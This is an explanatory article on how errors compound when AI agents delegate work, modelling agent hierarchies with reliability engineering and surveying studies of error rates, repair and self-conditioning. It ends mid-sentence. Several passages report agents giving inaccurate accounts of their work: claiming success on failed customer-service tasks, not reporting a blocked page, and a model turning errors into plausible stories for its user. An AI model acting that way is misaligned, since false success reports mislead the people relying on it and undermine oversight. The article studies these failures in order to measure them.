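# How errors compound when AI agents delegate work: probabilistic models

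## Delegated work as a network of unreliable steps

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can work through a long task alone or split it and hand the pieces to other running copies of itself or of another model. Those copies may split their pieces again. Each copy sometimes makes mistakes, and the person who asked usually sees only the finished result. To estimate how often that result is right, one can treat the hierarchy as a network of unreliable steps, assign each step a probability of failure, and use the dependencies between steps to calculate how often everything succeeds. This approach covers honest mistakes, such as a misread chart or a wrong date. Deliberate deception by a model would need a separate analysis.

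The mathematics is older than computers. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet stated the jury theorem, which assumes that voters judge independently. If each is right more than half the time, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority, and if each is right less than half the time, it is less likely to. Reliability engineering, the study of how often machines fail, contributed the rule for parts that must all work, known as Lusser's law after Robert Lusser, who worked with Erich Pieruschka on the German V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) examined how to build dependable computing machines from parts that each fail occasionally, including the parts that count the votes. The lectures treat error as "an essential part of the process"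 rather than an outside accident.

### Orchestrator, lead and worker

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) compares two ways of finding the release years of five novels, among them *The Hobbit* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In the first, a single model searches the web for one book after another, and everything it reads accumulates in its context, the text it works from. In the second, one instance, the orchestrator, writes five short briefs and sends each to a separate instance, a worker, which does the searching and returns a year. A worker starts with only its brief. The orchestrator receives the year but none of the search behind it, which keeps its context short. This is useful because models tend to get less accurate as their context grows, but it also means the orchestrator cannot see how a worker arrived at its answer.

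For a larger request, say twenty books from five genres, the orchestrator can put one instance in charge of each genre. Each of these instances, called a lead, briefs four workers, collects the four years they return into a report and sends it to the orchestrator. An instance's fan-out is the number of instances it delegates to, so the orchestrator has a fan-out of five and each lead has a fan-out of four. Depth is the number of levels of delegation between the orchestrator and the workers, which is two in this case.

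Names for these roles vary. Stojanovska and colleagues call the workers executors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call them delegates in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). They point out that delegates generally don't see the full task, so a poor division of the work at the top affects everything below. Anthropic calls the orchestrator in its research system the "lead agent". In a description that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources.

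### Error rates and independence

The error rate of a step, written e, is the probability that the step returns a wrong result. A worker that gets the year wrong for two books in a hundred has e = 0.02 and succeeds with probability 1 − e = 0.98.

Two errors are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. If two workers with e = 0.02 look up the same book and their errors are independent, both get it wrong with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or once in 2,500 books. If instead every web page that misleads one worker also misleads the other, each still has an error rate of 0.02, but they are both wrong once in 50 books. Independence is therefore a strong assumption, and a doubtful one for copies of a single model, which have the same training and much the same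 weaknesses.

### When every part must be right

A table of five release years is entirely right only if every year in it is right. An arrangement that succeeds only if all its parts succeed is a series composition, and with independent errors the success probabilities multiply:

P(all right) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Two workers with e = 0.02 on two different books are both right with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. NIST, the US standards institute, says in its engineering handbook that this formula assumes that the components fail independently, at least until the first failure, and that the system fails as soon as one component does. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same product to language-model workflows, with a separate error rate for each step.

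Steps are in series if the task succeeds only when all of them succeed, regardless of when they run. A programmer would say that five workers searching at the same time run in parallel, but they are still in series if the table must include all five years.

If errors tend to coincide, the product can be wrong for a series, but only by underestimating its reliability. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when the errors in a chain of agents are positively associated, the probability that no agent fails is at least as high as the product. Fewer tables contain an error when the errors fall in the same ones. If the two workers above always failed on the same occasions, both years would be right 98% of the time instead of 96.04%.

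Long products of numbers close to 1 are hard to read, but logarithms turn them into sums. The weight of a step is h = −ln(1 − e), where ln is the natural logarithm, and H is the sum of the weights of all the steps. The probability that every step is right is exp(−H). A step with e = 0.02 has weight 0.0202 and a step with e = 0.01 has weight 0.01005, so for small error rates the weight nearly equals the error rate. The weights of these two steps add up to 0.03025, and exp(−0.03025) = 0.9702, which is also the product 0.98 × 0.99.

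The sum is convenient because an extra step adds one term without changing the others, and the largest term identifies the step that adds the most risk. NIST likewise advises engineers to multiply reliabilities and add failure rates for parts that wear out over time. At high error rates, a step's weight is well above its error rate. A step that fails half the time has a weight of 0.69, and a step that always fails has infinite weight because the other steps cannot save the result.

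### When one good copy is enough

Some tasks allow a second attempt to stand in for the first. Suppose two workers independently write the same piece of code, and a set of tests accepts any correct version and rejects any incorrect one. The piece is missing only if both workers fail. This is a parallel composition, and here the failure probabilities multiply:

P(all copies wrong) = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

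If two workers attempt the same step and each fails independently one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. Coinciding errors make this arrangement less reliable, because two copies that always fail together still fail one time in ten, the same as a single worker.

*Reliability*, a set of notes from the University of Texas, illustrates redundancy with a stereo system that needs its CD player, its amplifier and at least one of its two speakers. A dead speaker makes no sound, so the listener hears the good one without having to choose. The comparison with language models breaks down here, because a worker that is wrong still returns a year. If one worker answers 2016 and another 2022, the orchestrator can tell that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Failure probabilities therefore multiply only if any correct copy suffices and something can recognise it. Good tests can do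 this for code, and proof-checking software for mathematics.

If nothing can identify the correct copy, the orchestrator may have to take a vote. NIST's handbook covers this with the "r out of n" model, in which a system works as long as at least r of its n parts work. Setting r = n gives a series system, and r = 1 gives a parallel system. A majority vote among three workers is a 2 out of 3 system, provided that two correct answers agree and can therefore outvote a wrong one.

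A real hierarchy usually has most pieces of a task in series, because every piece must be right, and a few difficult pieces attempted by several workers in parallel. NIST's method replaces each group of parts with one equivalent part and repeats until a single part remains. For example, a lead agent might need two pieces of code. The hard one has an error rate of 0.10, so two workers attempt it and tests select a correct version. The easy one goes to a single worker with an error rate of 0.02. The lead then joins the pieces, with an error rate of 0.01.

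The pair of workers on the hard piece is equivalent to one worker with an error rate of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The group is then a series of three steps, which succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.960. Without the second copy, it would be 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.873. An orchestrator above this lead can count the whole group as one step with an error rate of about 0.04 and repeat the calculation at its own level.

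Some systems cannot be reduced this way, and for those NIST refers engineers to more complex methods such as event trees. Delegation can easily produce such a system. If several branches are supposed to back each other up but all rely on one worker's search, a calculation that treats them as independent will overstate their protection.

### Errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

Some errors are easy to detect, such as a search that times out, a program that crashes, or a reply that reads "I could not open the page". The software that runs these hierarchies is built for such errors. *Agent Mesh* (2026) lists its usual protections as a retry when the program reports a fault, a limit on the number of steps, and a time limit. None of these detects a silent error, such as a wrong year in the right format, so the error passes up the hierarchy as fact.

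A retry is a second copy that runs only when the first has visibly failed, so it does not reduce silent errors. Suppose a worker errs 2% of the time, and half of these errors are visible. One retry, with the same overall error rate, leaves the silent 0.01 unchanged and cuts the visible 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The total falls from 0.02 to 0.0102, nearly all of it silent. This calculation also assumes that the second attempt fails independently of the first. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, an accuracy figure does not distinguish an agent that fails at random from one that fails on particular tasks, and a retry does little for the second kind of agent.

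An error that is obvious to one agent can also go unnoticed by the agent that delegated the task. In one case traced by Stojanovska and colleagues, an orchestrator told a worker to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors kept the worker from opening the page. The worker did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason. Instructing workers to report failed retrievals brought only limited gains.

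Orchestrators can also pass errors to workers. Another orchestrator had to find the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, but in its brief it asked for a film of that title. A worker can follow such a brief faithfully and still put a wrong entry in the table.

Reid and colleagues describe an undetected error spreading through a hypothetical manufacturing company. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. These later agents all do their jobs properly. Reid and colleagues argue that language-model agents typically accept such input as a valid premise, where a human colleague might have questioned it. If so, a series system is the right model, because one wrong step makes the result wrong however well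 the later steps go.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* acknowledges that later agents can partly make up for earlier errors, which would make the product of the steps' success rates too pessimistic. But an agent higher up can also damage good work. In one trace from *Lost in Delegation*, a worker correctly reported 2016 as the year of *A Gathering of Shadows*, but the orchestrator dismissed the answer in its reasoning in favour of 2022, from memory. Gathering and merging results can also fail, so these steps need their own error rates.

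### An example system

The test case is the request for the release years of twenty books. One orchestrator delegates to five leads, each lead delegates to four workers, and each worker looks up one book.

| Step | Number of steps | Error rate of each |
|---|---|---|
| Worker finds a year | 20 | 0.02 |
| Lead writes a report | 5 | 0.01 |
| Orchestrator merges the reports | 1 | 0.01 |

The rate for a lead is the probability that it gets its report wrong when all four workers were right, and the rate for the merge is the probability that the orchestrator gets the table wrong when all five reports were right. Errors are silent and independent, and no instance corrects another's mistake. A misleading brief counts as an error by the worker that received it. The model starts with no copies or checks, and a single wrong year makes the table wrong.

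These rates are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic, and they are optimistic. When Stojanovska and colleagues required orchestrators to delegate every item, four models from 2025 averaged 77% accuracy on facts from before their training data ended and 66% on later ones. In the example, each step goes right at least 98% of the time. How often is the whole table right?

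## Deciding what counts as an error and measuring its rate

The error rates in the example are assumptions. To replace them with measurements, we must first decide what counts as a wrong result, and that decision can change the rate several-fold. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, encountered this problem in a pilot of 1,000 calls to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. They generated 100 arithmetic word problems, each with six operations and a whole-number answer. They instructed the model at the top of the prompt to finish with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and the number. They put irrelevant prose without digits before the problem, in five amounts from none to about 63,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model tried each problem twice at each length.

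| Tokens of context | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The extra text had no detectable effect on the arithmetic, although the pilot could have missed a change of about four percentage points. However, with the longest extra text, the model did not follow the instruction about the answer line in 51 of its 200 replies. The number was still right in 47 of those 51, so a lead that reads the whole reply would be misled by only four of them, while a program that searches for the line would reject them all. The same calls therefore have an error rate of 6% for the lead and 29.5% for the program, which shows that an error rate depends on the definition of failure as well as on the model and the task. A poorly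 designed grader that took the last whole number in each reply produced a different curve again, because it sometimes picked up a remainder from the working.

It helps to record missing answer lines separately from wrong numbers, because software can detect a missing line and ask again, but nothing in the reply shows that a number is wrong. Another option is to repair badly formatted replies, as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* when they first measured error rates on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. For the full run they discarded such replies instead, because bad formatting often went with confused reasoning. The arithmetic pilot gives little support for discarding them. At 63,000 tokens the number was wrong in 4 of the 51 replies without an answer line (8%) and in 8 of the 149 with one (5%), so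 discarding would have lost 47 right answers to remove 4 wrong ones.

Even a publication year needs a definition, because a book can come out in different years in different countries. *The Hobbit*, for example, was published in Britain in 1937 and in the United States in 1938. In the example system, the correct year is the year the book was first published anywhere, and a worker errs if its lead takes a different year from its reply.

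### Benchmark scores and error logs

An error rate from a published benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, depends on that benchmark's mix of tasks, and the mix in actual use may differ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability relative to an operational profile, the distribution of tasks that a model will be given in use. A worker that easily finds the publication years of famous novels may do much worse on obscure ones.

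Answer keys also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because an earlier audit had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in them. Mistakes in the key matter most when errors are rare. If a worker errs on 2% of books and the key is wrong on another 2%, the measured error rate is about 4%.

A benchmark score also combines failures that an agent admits with silent failures, which it reports as successes. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, separated the two in 9,876 customer-service runs by comparing each agent's closing message with the final state of the database. Agents failed 22% of retail tasks and 11% of telecom tasks. They claimed success in 47% of the retail failures and 3% of the telecom failures, so silent failures made up about 10% of retail runs and 0.4% of telecom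 runs. Advani suggests that telecom agents made fewer false claims because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently.

Logs of tool errors rarely capture silent failures, in which a tool returns bad data without reporting an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research databases with slightly wrong requests. Eleven of them answered at least one such request with a success code and wrong or incomplete data. Some ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which inflated one count by a factor of 691. In runs where a test server had a fault of this kind, seven open-weight models reported a wrong count 74% of the time. If one lookup in a hundred met such a fault, it would add about 0.0074 to e without appearing in the log.

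A log that lists only tool names is weaker still, because it omits the arguments passed to the tools, where an error such as a misnamed filter would appear. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated identical requests and scored the similarity of the runs from 0 to 1. The sequence of tools scored 0.87, but the arguments scored 0.69. Agents can also breach policy without triggering a tool error. In tests of an airline agent, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that no tool error marked the runs that broke the rules.

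Even an error that a tool reports may disappear before anyone reads the result. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a personal assistant in daily use that had 4,286 unit tests. Its model sometimes turned an error into a fluent, plausible story for the user. An audit of 15 incidents found that the system's 827 governance checks had prevented none of them, though they would have blocked 87% from recurring.

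### Sampling steps and assigning errors

The alternative is to take a random sample of steps from real runs and compare their results with known answers. A step should count as wrong only if it introduced an error, not if it inherited one, because the rates in the example apply to steps whose inputs were right.

Meyerson and colleagues avoided inherited errors by supplying correct inputs. Their puzzle takes more than a million moves. Because the strategy is fixed, they knew the right position of the disks before every move. They gave models 10,000 randomly chosen positions and asked for the next move from each, so every wrong move was a new error.

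Most tasks have no such record of correct positions, but a grader can still judge what each step changed. In a ledger task, Anchan and Sen checked whether each transaction moved the balance by the right amount, whatever the balance had been. This did not work for percentage fees, because the right amount depends on the balance. The apparent error rate on fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth, but when the preceding balance was correct, about 5% of fees were wrong both early and late.

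When agents delegate, an error also has to be assigned to one of them. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs, assigns it to the instruction if the instruction already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out, and to the recipient if it departs from a sound instruction. Under this rule, the orchestrator that asked for a film called *The Calamity Club* made the error, not its worker. The example system assigns such errors to the worker instead, which gives the same total as long as each error is counted only once.

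A single mistake can be counted more than once because its effects can last for many steps. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, a median of 48 steps followed the original error. That error is also hard to identify. Two annotators studying the same run agreed on the responsible role 66% of the time and on the exact step 40% of the time. Separate rates for leads and workers will therefore be less certain than the rate for the whole system. Such collections also contain only failures, so they can show where errors start, but calculating a rate also requires the number of steps that went right.

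Some errors are not caused by any agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of a hierarchy with an orchestrator and four specialised agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. Human annotators had blamed one of the specialised agents in 21 of these cases. Error rates estimated from their labels would have counted these software faults as agent errors, so the software needs its own error rate.

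### Repeated runs of the same task

Suppose a worker in a test looks up each of 100 books five times. If the same few books cause nearly all the errors, the 500 lookups give an estimate of the average error rate that is little more precise than one from 100 lookups, one per book.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show how much tasks can differ in difficulty. They ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, five attempts would all have succeeded on 0.5% of the problems, and at least one would have succeeded on 88%. The real figures were 15.5% and 52.9%, because the agent could solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

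The margin of error has to account for this grouping. For their arithmetic pilot, Anchan and Sen drew many random samples of problems from their 100, with repeats allowed, and kept both attempts at each problem together. They recalculated the error rate for each sample and took the range that covered the middle 95% of the results. For the 29.5% rate, that range was 22.5% to 36.5%. To estimate an average error rate, it is therefore usually better to add new tasks than to repeat old ones.

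Running the same task several times also shows whether a second attempt would help. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that an agent solves in four runs out of five scores 0.36. A task that it always fails scores 1, so a high score can accompany a high error rate. Consistency was modest even in the newest models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also changed the accuracy of many models, so a good sample needs briefs as varied as those the orchestrator writes.

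Comparing two versions of a system also takes repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on all 500 problems could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, was set to zero. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that it takes about 9 runs to detect an improvement of two points and about 36 to detect one point, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

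### How many trials a small error rate needs

A worker that looks up n different books without a mistake may still have an error rate above zero. A reasonable upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no errors, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. A hundred lookups without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.03. It takes 300 to lower that limit to 0.01, and about three million to lower it to one in a million.

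The rule applies only when the worker makes no errors, and a worker with e = 0.02 would complete 150 lookups without a mistake only about one time in twenty. If a worker instead gets 15 of 750 different books wrong, the estimate of e is 0.02, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.03.

Another method is to start from a prior belief about e and update it with test results. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for an unknown probability. After f failures in n trials, a prior with parameters α and β becomes one with parameters α + f and β + n − f. If every value of e was equally likely at first (α = β = 1), 100 clean lookups give an average estimate of 0.0098 and a 95% upper limit of 0.029, very close to 3/n. The paper keeps separate estimates for each kind of task and tries a range of priors, because the choice of prior can affect the result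 when there are few trials.

Engineers have struggled for decades to measure very small failure rates. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the classical methods would need exorbitant amounts of testing. Calls to a small language model are cheap by comparison. Anchan and Sen paid about ten dollars for the 40,600 calls in their ledger experiment, so three million similar calls would cost around $740. It is harder to find three million different questions with an answer key that is itself almost free of errors.

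For some tasks, a program can write both the questions and the correct answers, though no such program exists for questions about the release years of obscure novels. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generates school mathematics problems from templates, with the eventual goal of measuring success rates of 99.999%. By the 3/n rule, testing that rate directly requires 300,000 answers without an error. The paper's method needs fewer model calls because it concentrates on the patterns in which a model fails, but it may work less well on single answers, where failures are more erratic.

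### From one worker to twenty

A modest uncertainty about one worker's error rate, e, becomes a large uncertainty about whether the whole table is right. If e lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the chance that 20 workers are all right lies between 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 and 0.97²⁰ = 0.54. The assumed value of 0.02 gives 0.67. The uncertainty does not average out over the 20 workers, because the same unknown e applies to all of them.

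Near e = 0.02, each additional 0.001 lowers the chance that all 20 years are right by about 1.4 percentage points. Estimating that chance to within five points therefore requires knowing e to within about 0.0037, which takes some 5,600 lookups of different books. Alternatively, one could run the whole set of 20 workers about 340 times, on new books each time, and count how often all 20 years are right. That takes 6,800 lookups, only about a fifth more, and does not assume that the workers' errors are independent. The same runs also give an estimate of e. If all 20 years are right clearly more often than (1 − e)²⁰ predicts, the errors are clustering in the same tables. But a direct count applies only to the arrangement that produced it, whereas separate rates for workers, leads and the merge can also be used to estimate the chance for a hierarchy that nobody has built yet.

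## How errors multiply along a chain of steps

Suppose a worker adds up a novel's sales from twenty annual reports. At each step it takes the running total, reads the figure in the next report and adds it. Leaving aside errors that happen to cancel, the total is right after n steps only if it was right after n − 1 steps and step n introduces no error. If Pₙ is the probability that the total is right after n steps, then

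Pₙ = Pₙ₋₁ × (1 − e)

The total starts at zero, which is right, so P₀ = 1. Applying the rule n times gives

Pₙ = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.02 and twenty steps, this is 0.67, as it was for the twenty workers.

Here e is the error rate of a step when all earlier steps were correct, since errors after the first make no difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a limit on the length of reliable reasoning, and the only error rate it uses is this one, for the same reason.

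The formula assumes that this error rate is the same at every step and on every task, and that no later step repairs a mistake. If the rate differs only between steps, for instance because it rises as the context fills, each step has its own factor 1 − e, and the weights −ln(1 − e) can still be added. Repairs and differences between tasks can change the result much more.

### The longest chain that meets a target

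To find how long a chain can be, set (1 − e)ⁿ equal to the target probability and take logarithms:

n = ln(target) / ln(1 − e)

Rounding down gives the longest chain that still meets the target.

| Error rate per step | 50% target | 80% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 34 steps | 11 steps | none |
| 0.01 | 68 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.001 | 692 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
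| 0.0001 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

With e = 0.02 no chain meets the 99% target, because even a single step is right only 98% of the time.

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of completing them all correctly falls below 50%. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it raises this limit from 34 steps to 68. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula and argues that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

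### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord measured task length in minutes of human work in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR estimated how long each task takes a person and summarised each agent by its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

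Ord's model gives each agent a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing in the next human-minute, given no failure so far, never changes. This is the product rule with very small steps. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the half-life:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

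The ratio between the horizons for two success rates p and q is ln(p)/ln(q) for any agent. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula gives it an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. The predicted 99% horizon is 51 seconds.

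Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted the agents about as well as the two-parameter curve METR had used. It fitted people less well. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate near 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data mixed people of different abilities.

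In February 2026, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is smaller. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

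This matters most for high success rates. With k = 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes, instead of 19 under a constant hazard, and a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds instead of 52. But METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull does. Ord concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain. The ratios of a third and a seventieth therefore follow from assuming a constant hazard and are not established facts about agents, and the ratio of a seventieth is the less certain of the two.

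### Errors that later steps repair

A falling hazard might mean that agents recover from some of their mistakes. A worker that notices a misread figure can go back and correct the total. Suppose that a right total becomes wrong with probability e at each step, as before, and that a wrong one becomes right with probability r, the repair rate. If wₙ is the probability that the total is wrong after n steps, then

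wₙ₊₁ = wₙ × (1 − r) + (1 − wₙ) × e

The first term covers totals that were wrong and stayed wrong, and the second covers new errors. In the long run the two flows balance. Setting wₙ₊₁ = wₙ = w gives w × r = (1 − w) × e, and therefore

w = e / (e + r)

Starting from a correct total, the probability of error approaches this level as

wₙ = e / (e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ]

With e = 0.02 and a repair rate of r = 0.2, the long-run probability that the total is wrong is 0.02/0.22, or 9%, and the chain has practically reached it after 20 steps. Without repair, the total is wrong 33% of the time after 20 steps and 98% of the time after 200. Repair keeps the probability lower because an error lasts only five steps on average. Even with r = 0.05, the long-run probability stays below 29%.

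The two-state chain suits tasks where only the final state matters. It doesn't suit tasks where a step sends a payment or deletes a file, because a mistake there may be impossible to undo by the time it's noticed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a related model to records of agents' runs. That model has more states, including two that the agent never leaves once it reaches them, success and fatal failure.

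Repair rates depend heavily on the information available. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, process a ledger and number each record. The model normally numbered the records without error. About 100 steps into each of 20 runs, Serval added ten to a number the model had just written. In all 20 runs, the numbering was still off by ten when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, Serval put a reminder of the correct count before every later message, and the model returned to the right number within two steps each time. So r was close to zero without the reminder and well above a half with it.

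An agent can have evidence of an error in its context and still carry on. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something the agents later saw or wrote contradicted it, but in 88% of those no agent acted on the evidence. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and none of the responses removed the error. These figures don't imply that r is zero, because a run in which an agent repaired its mistake would probably have succeeded and stayed out of the sample.

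Models that reason at length before answering may repair more of their errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, these models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as models that answer more directly. They recovered less often than the direct models on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading.

Repair may also not improve as models do. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find. If so, a better model could have both a lower e and a lower r. Halving both leaves e/(e + r) unchanged at 9%, although the chain takes longer to reach that level.

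### Errors that breed errors

An unrepaired error can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Accuracy also fell over the turns when the researchers scored each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was right.

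To test whether the decline came from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history, so context length did not explain their decline. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

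Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The researchers also read annotated failures from more realistic tests and judged that a similar effect had occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Those judgements are subjective, and an agent that repeats a bad plan may do so for other reasons.

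Newer studies find that errors tend to follow errors, but most do not isolate the cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports that models lost track of the state of a problem in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Self-conditioning could explain this difference, but so could a mixture of easy and hard problems, because a step that follows an error is more likely to belong to a hard problem. *FoE* (2026) describes a more direct mechanism, in which a model's reasoning uses one wrong intermediate result in several later calculations. Correcting one of those calculations does little good while the original error remains. When the models appeared to correct themselves, they often changed the wording but kept the wrong value.

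The same problem can affect retries. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent that tries again with its failed attempt still in context. The fitted model implies that the error rate per step is 7.1 times as high on the second attempt as on the first. If that ratio applied to a ten-step chain with e = 0.02, the first attempt would succeed 82% of the time and a retry only 22%. Yang estimated the ratio by fitting the model to success rates, not by scoring individual steps, so it may also reflect other differences, such as retries occurring mainly on hard tasks.

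Removing mistakes from the context can help, but mistakes often have consequences outside it. Sinha and colleagues found that showing models only the most recent turns helped in a task where older turns were unnecessary. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, saved 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, and let another model take over. They then scored the next few squares that still needed a correct value. When they edited the history to show the agent entering the right value but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of correct squares fell from 50% to 44%. A note that identified the mistake and gave the right value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. A lead agent that removes a worker's mistakes from the log before passing it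 on could therefore do harm, unless it also undoes what the worker did.

How much does self-conditioning change the estimate for a chain? *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple approximation, which it does not fit to data. If each earlier error raises the error rate by a fraction c of one, the average error rate at step t is about

e × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With e = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the average error rate reaches 5% at step 20, and the expected number of errors in 20 steps rises from 0.40 to 0.66. But the probability of no error is still 0.98²⁰ = 0.67. The rate stays at 0.02 until the first error, so the additional errors all occur in runs that have already failed.

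Self-conditioning can therefore mislead someone who uses the product rule, even though the rule still holds. In this example, the average error rate over all 20 steps is 0.033, and using that rate as e gives a success probability of only 0.967²⁰ ≈ 0.51. The rule's e should be estimated from steps with no errors before them.

Self-conditioning does more damage in a chain that relies on repair. If the first mistake raises e from 0.02 to 0.06 for the rest of the run, even after the worker corrects that mistake, the long-run error with r = 0.2 is 0.06/0.26, or 23%, instead of 9%.

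### Errors that cluster on hard tasks

So far every task has had the same error rate. Suppose instead that a tenth of tasks are hard, with e = 0.2 at each step, and that the worker never errs on the rest. The average error rate is still 0.02, but the probability that 20 steps all succeed is

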